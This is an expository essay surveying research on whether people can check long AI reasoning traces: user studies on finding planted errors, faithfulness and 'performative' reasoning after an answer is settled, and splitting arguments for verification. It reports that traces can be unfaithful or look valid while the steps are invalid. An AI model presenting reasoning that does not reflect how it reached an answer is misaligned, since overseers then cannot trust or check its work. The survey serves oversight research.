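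Viteri and DeDeo built a model of how people's confidence spreads through a proof when many routes connect its statements. In the model, believing a conclusion also makes a person more confident in the steps that lead to it. Even with a 1% error rate per step, the average belief in the theorem was above 90% for all 52 arguments they studied. This may explain why mathematicians trust long proofs, but it isn't evidence that their trust is justified, because the same process can make people confident of something false.

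### How much an expert needs to hear

An expert can often reconstruct a long proof from a few ideas. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested two measures that take this into account. The first, from 2007, is a proof's width, roughly the number of steps or ideas a person must hold in mind at once when nothing is written down. It resembles the number of pebbles, except that one idea may generate many steps.

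Hanna (2014), in *The Width of a Proof*, explains width with Gowers's example of multiplying 47 by 52 in one's head. The usual method requires remembering several digits. It is easier to work out 47 × 53 and subtract 47, because 47 × 53 is (50 − 3)(50 + 3), or 2,500 − 9. The answer is 2,491 − 47, or 2,444.

Hanna objects that the shortcut requires knowing the difference of two squares, which might take up more memory than a few digits. This matters less if the person already remembers the rule as a single chunk. She also suggests that width should reflect how long a person has to remember each item. Lindsay and colleagues measured something close to this by adding up the pebbles after every step.

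Gowers describes the second measure, "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", in his contribution to *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. In Gowers's version, a proof's complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest hints that would let experts rebuild it.

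One problem is that an expert without the hints could try every possible set of them. There are 2^k strings of k bits, or 1,024 for ten bits and about a billion for 30, so short hints save little work. Gowers therefore suggests the measure

2^k + t

where k is the length of the hints and t is the time an expert needs to rebuild the proof with them. Longer hints increase the first term and usually reduce the second. Gowers acknowledges that the formula leaves out the time an expert would spend exploring wrong hints. If each took as long as the right one, the search could take up to 2^k × t.

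He applies the idea to the unit distance problem, in which Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and a model at OpenAI found a construction that beats this. Gowers lists three hints that could have helped an expert find it:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalise it.
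3. Use number fields of higher and higher degree, but keep the norms of the prime ideals bounded.

The first hint takes one bit if the only alternative is to look for a proof. But most experts believed the conjecture, so Gowers thinks the hint should count for more. A standard way to adjust for surprise is to count log₂(1/q) bits for something the expert gave probability q. For an expert who thought there was a 5% chance that a counterexample existed, the hint would count for about 4.3 bits.

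The second hint refers to Erdős's own construction, a square grid. A mathematician can treat the grid's points as Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Other number systems behave similarly, so they are natural ones to try next.

The third hint came from Will Sawin, a mathematician who also contributed to the *Remarks*. He thought it would have helped an expert make substantial progress, though probably not finish the proof. The hint is useless to anyone who doesn't know algebraic number theory, and even Gowers, a Fields Medalist, says he lacks the background to assess the proof in detail. Gowers suspects that the full set of hints would be fairly short, but calls this speculation.

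Chunking and Gowers's measure both make difficulty depend on what the expert already knows. Gowers imagines a "hint book" in which the most useful general moves have the shortest codes, which would work much like a chess master's chunks. But chunks affect how much a person can hold in mind at once, while hints measure what the person could not have supplied unaided. A one-page proof with a bizarre idea may therefore need a long hint, even though a hundred pages of routine calculation may need almost none.

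An expert may be able to confirm a model's theorem by rebuilding the proof from short hints, without reading the model's reasoning trace. The expert would then be checking their own proof, and the model's version could still contain a mistake. If the expert fails to rebuild the proof, they can't tell whether the theorem is false or the hints were too brief.

### Where the graph misleads

Pebble counts and error rates are only as reliable as the graph they are based on, and writers often leave out premises. The argument about average speed depends on an unstated false premise, that the driver spends equal time at each speed. A graph drawn from the text would have no node for that premise, so a reader could check every node and still miss the mistake.

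A step can also be too coarse. Viteri and DeDeo counted 475 statements in Euclid's text on geometry. A version for the proof assistant Coq had 174,597, about 370 times as many, even though they cut off the network of statements at a certain depth. They coded Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by hand as 142 statements. A reader could get through those in under three hours at a minute each, but only a specialist could supply the steps missing between them.

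Error rates per step mean little unless the steps are of similar size. A checker that wrongly flags 1% of steps raises about 50 false alarms in a 5,000-step argument. Splitting each step into ten makes every step easier to judge, but the checker then has 50,000 steps to review, and its rate would have to fall to 0.1% to keep the total at 50.

Counting pebbles also gives a short equation and a page-long formula equal weight. Lindsay and colleagues suggest giving longer or more deeply nested expressions more weight. This should help when readers don't recognise the formula, but a specialist may remember a long, familiar formula more easily than a short, unfamiliar one.

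Besides checking the steps in a reasoning trace, the reader often has to work out which earlier statements each step depends on. A model may, without saying so, reuse a result from an approach it has abandoned. A trace of 5,000 statements contains about 12.5 million pairs in which the earlier statement might be a premise of the later one. If the model listed the premises of each step, the reader could go straight to them but would still have to check that the list was complete.

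## Experiments on people reading model reasoning

The effort needed to check an argument depends on how often people catch mistakes and how often they raise false alarms. Several research groups have measured one or both of these rates on reasoning written by a language model, though mostly with traces of only a few steps.

### Finding a planted error

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people, recruited through class announcements at a university, to judge reasoning traces in six formats. GPT-5 wrote all the traces, with different instructions for each format. The problems involved grade-school arithmetic, logic, or facts that the model had to combine from several passages. Lim and colleagues kept 27 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format. The traces averaged just under four steps.

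They then planted one error in some of the traces, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Each participant looked for errors in all six versions of one problem, some sound and some faulty. Participants could pick a step as the error, say there was no error, or say they couldn't tell.

| Format | What the model wrote | Picked the faulty step | False alarms on sound traces | Overall favourite |
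|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | an answer, with no instruction to reason | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step by step | reasoning in order | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Majority vote | five attempts, of which readers saw one from the majority | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan-and-Solve | a plan, then the solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Least-to-Most | a series of smaller questions with answers | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
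| Buffer of Thoughts | a general method, then its use on the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Plain step-by-step traces did best on both measures, but more people preferred Plan-and-Solve, where readers failed to pick the faulty step over 40% of the time. A developer who chose a format by user preference would therefore have picked one of the worst for checking. People were partly right about which formats helped them find errors. The plain format got the most votes (16) for making errors easy to notice, but more people chose Least-to-Most (13) than the plain format (10) as the one that made errors easiest to locate.

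The differences in false alarms are uncertain because the samples are small. Each participant judged each format once, so each row of the table is based on at most 50 judgements, divided between sound and faulty traces. The rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would fit 2 false alarms out of 26 and 5 out of 24, and chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% in finding errors is much harder to explain by chance.

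Lim and colleagues also planted the errors unevenly. They put errors in the arithmetic and logic problems in all six formats, but in the factual questions only in Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts, where they could change a fact without altering the source passages. The 90.5% figure for Least-to-Most therefore includes factual questions, which the 95.5% figure for plain traces excludes. The comparison between plain traces and Plan-and-Solve doesn't have this flaw, but the two formats came from different instructions, so the texts may also have differed in length and detail. And because participants saw the same problem six times, they could spot an error without checking the reasoning, by noticing a number that appeared in only one version.

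In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) kept the reasoning the same and varied only its display. They randomly assigned 125 undergraduates to plain text or one of three interactive layouts, and each student judged ten solutions to grade-school arithmetic problems. One layout was a graph with a box for each quantity and lines for the operations connecting them. Students located the faulty step 66.1% of the time with plain text and 85.2% with the graph. They spent about a minute on each solution in every layout.

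The graph shows which earlier results each step uses, so the reader doesn't have to work that out. This may be why the graph helped but Plan-and-Solve, which adds a plan without marking the premises of each step, did not.

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were faulty. A student who pressed "incorrect" every time would have scored 90% on judging whether the solutions were right, better than the 85.6% that students averaged with the graph. This shortcut doesn't work when students must name the faulty step, but each student saw only one sound solution, so the experiment provides very little evidence about false alarms. Zhou and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and response time, which is very unlikely to be correct for all three.

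Readers of plain text did far worse in this experiment than in Lim and colleagues' (66.1% against 95.5%), although both used school-level problems. Zhou and colleagues planted nine kinds of error, including missing steps and wrong units, and their students never saw a second version of the same problem. Neither figure is a general rate at which people catch mistakes, and both come from very short traces. Zhou and colleagues limited theirs to four to seven steps because longer ones might overburden the participants.

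### Longer traces

Models often write much more than seven steps. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of over 15,000 tokens on maths questions for a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. That is about 11,000 words, or 47 minutes of reading at Brysbaert's average speed.

Felder and colleagues gave 18 people complete DeepSeek-R1 traces, either as raw text or in one of two visual layouts that grouped the text into phases with summaries. With raw text, 17 of the 18 judged correctly whether the model's answer was right, while 17 did with one layout and 16 with the other. The problems were so easy, though, that readers didn't need the trace. One problem was to work out how many clips Natalia sold altogether if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May.

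The layouts did help people describe what the model had done, and people found the work less demanding. One participant noticed that in all three traces, the model had solved the problem by the end of the second of four phases. In the trace for a history question, 88% of the steps went back over work the model had already done.

Other readers have also found raw traces tiring. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) describes an experiment in which different groups rated raw DeepSeek-R1 traces, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, or correct traces generated by an algorithm. The raw traces scored 3.46 for comprehensibility, and the other three scored between 4.27 and 4.56. People who read the raw traces also reported more effort and frustration. These ratings don't measure whether readers caught mistakes, which people can do even when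 they find a text unpleasant to read.

The same gap affects *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), which used the longest traces that researchers have asked readers to check for errors. It first surveyed nine experienced users, who read a faulty trace and tried to find and explain its errors. Several complained that the trace was too long and had no summary. Four said they couldn't follow conclusions back to their premises, particularly where the model had corrected itself or changed direction.

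Chen and colleagues then built a tool called ReasonDiag. It splits a trace into sentences and uses a language model to identify the premises of each one. It looks up factual claims on the web and translates inferences into formal logic so that a program can test whether the conclusion follows. The user sees a diagram with suspect sentences in red and lines showing which later sentences depend on them.

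Sixteen people tried the tool on two traces. One was a 97-step solution to a calculation problem. A mathematics student started from its final answer and followed the red lines back to the original mistake. The model had written that it needed to borrow one from the thousands column but had not reduced the digit there. In the other trace, about baseball statistics, a participant noticed that the model had introduced a figure with "but I'm not sure" and later treated it as established without any new evidence.

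The participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. Chen and colleagues conclude that it helps people more than reading plain text, but they did not count the errors people found with or without it.

They did measure ReasonDiag's accuracy, on 1,171 checkable sentences from 13 traces. On average it caught 80% of the faulty sentences in a trace, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. GPT-5, when simply asked to judge each sentence, caught 66%, and 43% of its flags were right. A person using ReasonDiag has far fewer sentences to examine, but most of them are false alarms. Many of these arise when the tool wrongly flags one early sentence and then flags everything that depends on it, so the user can sometimes dismiss a whole group at once. Errors the tool misses have no red mark, so a user who trusts the colours may never look at them.

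Many users can't read the full trace. Chen and colleagues found that in March 2026 OpenAI and Google showed only summaries of their models' reasoning, while DeepSeek and Qwen showed the complete text. This is one reason so many of these experiments use DeepSeek's models.

### Does length make readers less accurate?

The obvious way to test whether length makes errors harder to find is to give people short and long versions of the same trace, with the same error in each, and compare how many find it. No published experiment appears to have done this with traces as long as those current models produce, so researchers don't know whether readers who find 95% of the errors in four-step traces would find 90% or 30% in four-thousand-step traces.

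Two experiments varied the length of a model's answer or explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people explanations of three lengths and asked how likely the model's answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. Most participants didn't know the subjects well enough to answer the questions themselves, so they may have taken length as a sign of knowledge.

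*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) reports that when the model was wrong, people were most likely to answer correctly after reading an output of medium length. After a short or long one, they more often chose the model's wrong answer. Length made little difference when the model was right. A short output may give the reader too little to check and a long one too much, but the experiment measured whether people answered correctly, not whether they could identify the faulty step.

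Comparing long and short traces as models naturally write them would not show whether people can check the reasoning. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports that among traces for the same question, the shorter ones are more often correct, so a reader who distrusted long traces would do well without checking anything.

A better experiment would compare a trace containing one planted error with a shorter version that leaves out the abandoned attempts and repeated checks. Another pair of traces would differ in how many steps the argument needs. Half the traces would be sound, and the problems would be too hard for readers to solve quickly. Editing would be enough to fix the problem if readers did worse only when the abandoned attempts and repeated checks were left in, but not if they also did worse on arguments that need more steps.

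### Predicting what influenced the model

All these experiments are about judging whether the reasoning is right. People also use traces to find out how the model reached its answer, and they seem to be much worse at this.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, used a removal test to find which earlier sentences influence a later one. They deleted one sentence from a reasoning trace, kept the others, and had the model rewrite the later sentence with random word choice turned off. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions by picking the influential sentence out of four.

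In one question, the model had to work out how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four candidates were:

- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: a remark about understanding the components first

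The right answer is C, though B seems the natural choice because it contains the distance. When C was deleted, the model began a different sentence about what it should find first. Deleting B made no such difference, probably because the model could still read the distance in the original question.

On average, participants got 29% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant got 48%. Taking the most popular answer to each question raised the score only to 40%, and participants who spent longer on a question did no better. Participants scored 38% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 but 21% on those from Qwen-3.

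Someone could check the whole solution perfectly and still fail this test. To check that each sprint is 60 metres, a reader only has to look at the question, and what the model would have written without sentence C is irrelevant. Someone could also pass the test and miss an invalid step. A false statement can influence a model just as a true one can, so knowing that one sentence led to another doesn't show that the inference was sound.

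The removal test also measures influence narrowly. If two sentences contain the same fact, deleting either may change nothing, although the model needed one of them. Deleting a sentence may also change only the order in which the model writes things. Levy and colleagues could not test the sentence immediately before the later one, where a reader would often look first, because the model would just write it again. The result shows that people can't predict how a deletion affects the model's next sentence. They might do better at judging which facts mattered to the final answer.

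Lim and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this, though. They asked participants which step led most directly to the answer. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, readers of plain step-by-step traces scored only 0.30, even though they had only about four steps to choose from.

An applicant who wants to know whether a postcode affected a loan decision would learn more from rerunning the model with the postcode changed than from reading the trace. Most readers can't rerun the model, but a regulator with access to it could.

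### Right answers from wrong steps

A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the trace is sound either. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on artificial word problems for which a program can identify exactly which quantities each step should use. In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). To count the organs in each manatee, the model should add the glands to the ilea. If it used the number of manatees instead of the number of glands, it would get the same total, and a reader who checked only the sum would approve the step.

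The models were trained on valid traces of up to 15 operations. On problems of lengths seen in training, correct answers nearly always came with valid traces. On the hardest problems, with up to 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of these traces had no errors in form or arithmetic and were invalid only because a step used the wrong quantities. To catch such a mistake, a reader has to check where each number came from as well as what the model did with it.

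In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces from unrelated problems. These models never wrote a valid trace, but they correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar length, mostly the shorter ones. Models trained on slightly scrambled traces did almost as well as those trained on clean ones, and they never wrote a valid trace either.

These models had 124 million parameters and were trained only on such problems, so the 31.6% can't be applied to a leading model. The problems also use arithmetic that wraps round after 22, as a clock does after 12. With only 23 possible values, two quantities will be equal by coincidence more often than in ordinary arithmetic, and a wrong step is more likely to produce the right number. Puduppully and colleagues add that an invalid trace doesn't show that the model did no useful reasoning internally.

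Larger models make a different kind of harmless mistake. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traces 123 wrong steps that QwQ-32B made on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The model did not use 98 of them in its final answers, largely because it had backtracked and abandoned that line of reasoning. The share of unused wrong steps was much lower for some other models on the same problems.

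A reader can find a real error in such a trace without showing that the answer is wrong. They also need to know whether any later step relies on the error. A reader who knew which steps the answer depended on could skip the rest. In QwQ-32B's traces, that would mean skipping most of the errors and much of the text.

### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Some text in a trace may not influence the answer, even when that text is correct. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for when a model settles on its answer. At the end of each step, they converted the model's internal state into probabilities for the next word and recorded the probability of the correct answer. They counted the model as committed once this probability passed 30%, and got similar results with thresholds from 10% to 50%. They also checked whether the answer had already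 appeared in the text by that point.

The two measures agreed at 61.9% of steps across nine openly available models and seven sets of problems. Agreement ranged from 4% to 92% and depended more on the task than on the model. In 58% of the mismatches, the probability of the answer had already stabilised, and the model kept writing reasoning that hardly changed it. When Li and colleagues replaced the text of such steps with other text, the models' accuracy barely changed.

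Their measure tracks only the correct answer, so a model that had firmly settled on a wrong one would look undecided. The measure also doesn't show that the whole trace was for display. Writing out the reasoning tended to help most on the tasks where the two measures agreed least. A model may need the first part of its trace to reach an answer and then keep writing after it has one. That would fit Korbak and colleagues' argument that hard problems require models to do some of their reasoning in text.

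Readers can misjudge the later part of a model's reasoning. Several participants in Felder and colleagues' study were surprised by how often the model rechecked its work, and some doubted the answer more because of it. Other readers might count each recheck as another reason to trust the answer. Neither reaction is justified if the model had already settled on its answer and the rechecks could not have changed it. A reader can still treat a recheck as an argument for the answer and test it by working through the calculation to see whether the result is the same.

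## Splitting an argument into parts people can check

We could split a trace of four thousand steps among a thousand people, with each checking four steps, instead of asking one person to check them all. This is one form of factored cognition, which Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought is a research organisation that ran many of the early experiments on the idea.

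Any method of checking an argument in parts has to deal with three kinds of failure. Suppose a city estimates the cost of a new tram line by giving each item to a different person. Whoever prices the track may not know that the route crosses a marsh, because the split has lost that context. The split itself may be wrong because the list leaves out maintenance, and careful work on the other items won't reveal the omission. Or every estimate may be right, but the person who adds them up mixes yearly costs with one-off costs.

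### Splitting a question

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed splitting questions into smaller ones as a way to train AI on tasks too large for a person to judge. In their main example, a person choosing between two designs for a transit system asks copies of an AI model to compare the designs' usefulness, costs and risks. Each of these questions can be split further, such as cost into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city.

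The person combines the answers, which involves value judgements such as how much risk to accept. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. Copies of the improved model help with harder questions, and the process repeats. Christiano and colleagues call this iterated amplification.

They assume that a person with several copies of the model can do better than one copy alone. They point out that the split doesn't have to be efficient, because training can build on even a small improvement. This is a good reply if the aim is better answers, but it is less reassuring for someone checking a particular answer, because a split that helps on average can still leave out whatever makes that answer wrong.

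The experiments used five artificial tasks and involved no people. A short program split the questions into parts. In one task, the model had to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated a given number of times. For 40 shuffles, the program has the model find the item's position after 20, then find where an item starting from there would be after 20 more. The model learned the tasks this way almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers.

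Such questions need almost no context, and the program had the right split built in. Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. The trained model also answers in one go, by a method that may not resemble the split, so someone reading its answer has no parts to check.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought tried something similar with people in late 2018. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in ten-minute turns. One puzzle was to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. After each turn, the player handed the code and notes to someone who had not seen the earlier work.

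The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes for a puzzle. The relay took 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, so people working alone would probably have solved far more in the same time. But the players had little practice, some puzzles got only a few turns, and there was no comparison group of people working alone. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than people working alone.

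Players spent much of their time recovering lost context. One recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading them. That player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

The longest chain had 41 players, and a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end. To find it, a player had to understand both the puzzle and the program, which was hard to do in ten minutes. Adding players to the chain didn't give anyone more time.

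Players in the relay could see everything their predecessors had left, but Ought also built software that restricted what each person saw. Ought (2018) describes giving each part of a problem a time budget and limiting how many characters could pass in or out of it.

*Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of Minesweeper, a game in which players deduce where mines are hidden. Players' accuracy depended on the order of the subproblems and on whether they could record intermediate results. A good split therefore also needs a sensible order and a place for notes, even when one person does all the work.

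### Judging one step of an argument

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports the most direct test of whether splitting an argument helps people check it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, with a few subclaims and a short quotation to support each one. Another expert added quotations that counted against the argument.

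Each judge saw one step of an argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Some judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim. Others assumed the subclaims were true and judged whether they supported the main claim. None saw the review. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed. The 49 arguments averaged about four steps each.

The judges disagreed widely, so the result depended heavily on the rule for combining their estimates. The table shows three of the rules Ought tried.

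| A step passes if | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | All claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| roughly the most sceptical judge gives it over 29% | 38% | 90% | 67% |
| the judge a quarter of the way up gives it over 50% | 50% | 60% | 59% |
| the middle judge gives it over 75% | 25% | 60% | 55% |

Since 25 of the 49 claims were false, someone who rejected every claim would have been right 51% of the time. The strictest-looking rule in the table, which requires 75%, was right only slightly more often. The most successful rule accepted nine true claims and only one false one, but Ought chose these rules after seeing the data, so that rule might do less well on a new set of arguments.

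One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called the activists "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature. Other parts of the review showed that they were older, but no short quotation did, so the judges lacked the context they needed.

Another false claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The two subclaims, that he emphasised the film's politics and that he was excited to see the film spread, were reasonable. Judges accepted the step from these to the main claim, though neither subclaim supported it. Ebert was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history rather than its political statement.

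The experts who built the arguments also made mistakes. Under the middle rule in the table, Ought wrongly rejected 12 true claims, and in eight of them it attributed much of the failure to an expert's choice of claim, subclaims or quotations. Ought suggested letting critics write objections in their own words, because they can't use a quotation to point out that something is missing. It also suggested larger arguments with simpler steps, but had not yet tested either change.

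### Summarising a book in layers

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) applied splitting to a much longer text. They wanted people to judge a model's summaries of whole novels without reading the novels. The model was a version of GPT-3 that could take in 2,048 tokens at a time.

1. A program cuts the book into passages.
2. The model summarises each passage, with summaries of earlier passages available as background.
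3. The program joins about a dozen of these summaries, and the model summarises the result.
4. The program and the model repeat this with the new summaries until only one remains.

Each round shortens the text by a factor of five to ten. At a factor of ten, a 200,000-word novel becomes 20,000 words, then 2,000, then 200.

To train the model, people wrote summaries or chose the better of two written by the model. They compared each summary with the text it directly summarised, which might consist of other summaries, rather than with the whole novel. Wu and colleagues estimate that judging summaries of whole books directly would have cost over 50 times as much per training example.

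They then tested the method on 40 popular books from 2020. Two people read each book in full, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5, but on average they were much worse than the human summaries. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries from any single stage, because mistakes from every stage carried over into the final summary.

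Some mistakes came from lost context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. That was clear from the rest of the chapter but not from the passage, so the model wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A person comparing the summary with the passage would have had no reason to object, and everyone working on a later stage would then have read that he had proposed.

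Splitting a text into parts can also lose information that is spread across them. For example, resentment between two characters may be the main theme of a book but build up through details too small to mention in a chapter summary. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn where to divide a text instead of relying on a fixed rule, but they doubt that this would solve every case.

The model also had trouble combining summaries. In a summary of Barack Obama's memoir, an earlier version of the model introduced someone called Laura and her breast cancer without explaining what she had to do with the rest. Wu and colleagues say that many of the summaries read like lists of events.

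A reader who doubts a fact in the final summary can trace it back through the earlier summaries to the original passage. This would expose the supposed marriage proposal if the reader also looked at the surrounding text. Tracing doesn't help with a theme that the model left out, because the reader has nothing to trace.

### Giving each step its premises

Splitting a reasoning trace is easier in one respect, because the trace already consists of steps, but it is difficult to decide what else a checker needs to read. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had a language model find the premises of each step. They wanted a set of premises that was sufficient to verify the step, with all of them necessary.

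A model then checked each step's calculations and, separately, whether the step followed from the question and its premises, assuming for this second check that the premises were true. Finally, a program followed the links between steps and marked any otherwise sound step that relied on a faulty one.

Here is this procedure applied to a short problem. A shop cuts the price of an £80 coat by 25%, then takes 10% off the reduced price. How much do two coats cost?

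| Step | Statement | Premises | Calculation correct? | Follows from premises? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% of £80 is £20 | question | yes | yes | sound |
| 2 | The reduced price is £80 − £20 = £60 | question, 1 | yes | yes | sound |
| 3 | The second discount is 10% of £80, or £8 | question | yes | no | faulty |
| 4 | The final price is £60 − £8 = £52 | 2, 3 | yes | yes | inherits an error |
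| 5 | Two coats cost 2 × £52 = £104 | question, 4 | yes | yes | inherits an error |

The second discount should be 10% of £60, which makes the correct answer £108. The checker can find the mistake by comparing step 3 with the question, without reading steps 1 and 2. Steps 4 and 5 then need only new numbers.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on 607 solutions to school and competition problems, averaging about seven steps each. The next table shows how often two models correctly classified steps in faulty solutions to grade-school problems.

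| Kind of step | Llama 3.1 70B, full solution so far | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | GPT-4o, full solution so far | GPT-4o, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 97% | 89% | 96% | 94% |
| Faulty | 61% | 75% | 48% | 55% |
| Inherits an error | 12% | 58% | 13% | 45% |

The largest gain is for inherited errors, but this is partly because a program now finds them by following links. The improvement on faulty steps is better evidence that a model checks more accurately when it has less text to read. Both models are old, and another model, o1-preview, supplied the reference answers. When two of the researchers inspected 71 samples, they found problems with four sets of premises and five error labels.

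The method also produces more false alarms. Some formats that split up the reasoning seemed to have the same effect on human readers. On sound solutions to competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B wrongly flagged 4% of steps when given the full solution so far and 22% when given only the premises. GPT-4o's rate rose from about 1% to 8%.

The rates stayed about the same when the models received the reference premises, so missing premises don't seem to explain them, even though a sound step looks unjustified without its premises. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that models reading a whole solution approve steps too readily. With less text, they may become more suspicious of both sound and faulty steps.

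The models also did much better on errors the researchers planted than on errors a model made naturally. When given the full solution, GPT-4o classified 75% of steps correctly in grade-school solutions with planted errors, compared with 54% in solutions with natural errors. Most of the experiments on human readers used planted errors. If people show the same difference, those experiments overestimate how many real mistakes readers catch.

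Only models checked the steps in this study. The closest evidence about people is that Zhou and colleagues' graph of the calculations helped students locate errors. Checking each step against its premises can also miss that a solution is unfinished. If the coat solution had used the right discount but stopped at the price of one coat, it would not have answered the question, even though every step was sound.

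### What a local check assumes

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn to check reasoning. It explicitly states the assumption behind methods that split an argument into parts, which is that an expert can judge each step from the problem and the steps before it, taking those earlier steps to be correct.

A "local" check can still require a lot of reading, because an expert checking step 4,000 may need to consult all 3,999 earlier steps. Mukherjee and colleagues make the stronger assumption that a small subset of those steps is enough. This is reasonable for school mathematics, but a claim that nothing else in a program calls a certain function depends on the entire program.

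Balcan and colleagues also note that checking steps this way doesn't show that the reasoning makes progress towards an answer. The checker would approve a trace made up entirely of true but irrelevant statements. They say extra assumptions about the expert can deal with this. Progress matters less in some uses, such as checking that no action in a plan is dangerous.

Under the local assumption, a good checker can greatly improve a mediocre author's results. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, and a problem takes 50 steps. Its chance of a fully correct solution is about 0.5%. If a perfect checker lets it retry each step up to four times, that chance rises above 99.9%.

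A real checker will sometimes accept a faulty step or reject a sound one, and Balcan and colleagues treat these two mistakes separately. The model builds on a faulty step that was accepted, but it can usually just try again after a sound one is rejected. They prove that in some cases, allowing one more wrong approval can avoid an arbitrarily large number of wrong rejections.

This means false alarms matter little when a model can rewrite the step, but a person who has to investigate each one still loses time. The work is mathematical and includes no tests of human checkers.

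### Citing the evidence

When reasoning draws on documents, a checker needs the relevant passages as well as the earlier steps. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) had models write traces in which each claim cites numbered passages of the source. A separate model then judges whether the source supports each claim, and the system bases its answer only on the claims that pass.

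They also test whether the cited passages make a difference. They replace the passages with a marker saying that the text has been removed, and ask the checking model again. Let p₀ be the probability that it gives the claim without the cited passages, p₁ the probability with them, and c the confidence that the claim requires. They measure the distance between two probabilities a and b, in bits, as

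D(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

and flag the claim if D(p₁, p₀) is smaller than D(c, p₀).

For example, a model might state with 90% confidence that a contract ends in March. If the checking model assigns this claim a probability of 5% without the cited clause and 60% with it, the claim needs about 3.4 bits of support but gets only 1.7, so it fails. If the probability with the clause were 95%, the claim would get 3.8 bits and pass. If the probability were 95% both with and without the clause, the citation would add no support and the claim would fail.

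Karim and colleagues tried this on a task in which a model had to report a value from earlier in a long text. With 2,048 tokens of filler, answers were correct in 99.5% of the traces that passed and 64% of those that failed. With half as much filler, 97% of the answers in failed traces were also correct, so failing was weak evidence of a wrong answer.

On ordinary reading-comprehension questions, only 21% of traces passed. Those traces gave the right answer 83% of the time, compared with 62% for the rest. Checking only the traces that failed would still have left a person with nearly four-fifths of all traces to read.

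In principle, citations let a person go straight to a few sentences instead of reading a whole document, but Karim and colleagues tested only models. A citation can mislead by leaving things out, as the quotations about "kids" and "brats" did. In the reading-comprehension test, the checking model received only the cited evidence, so it could not detect a sentence elsewhere that changed the meaning. Karim and colleagues add that passing the test doesn't prove that the trace shows how the model reached its answer.

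### Proofs in levels

Mathematicians have another way to divide an argument, which keeps the whole in view. In 1983 the mathematics educator Uri Leron proposed presenting proofs in levels. The top level gives the main line of the proof in a few statements, and each lower level fills in the details of the one above. The argument about primes could look like this:

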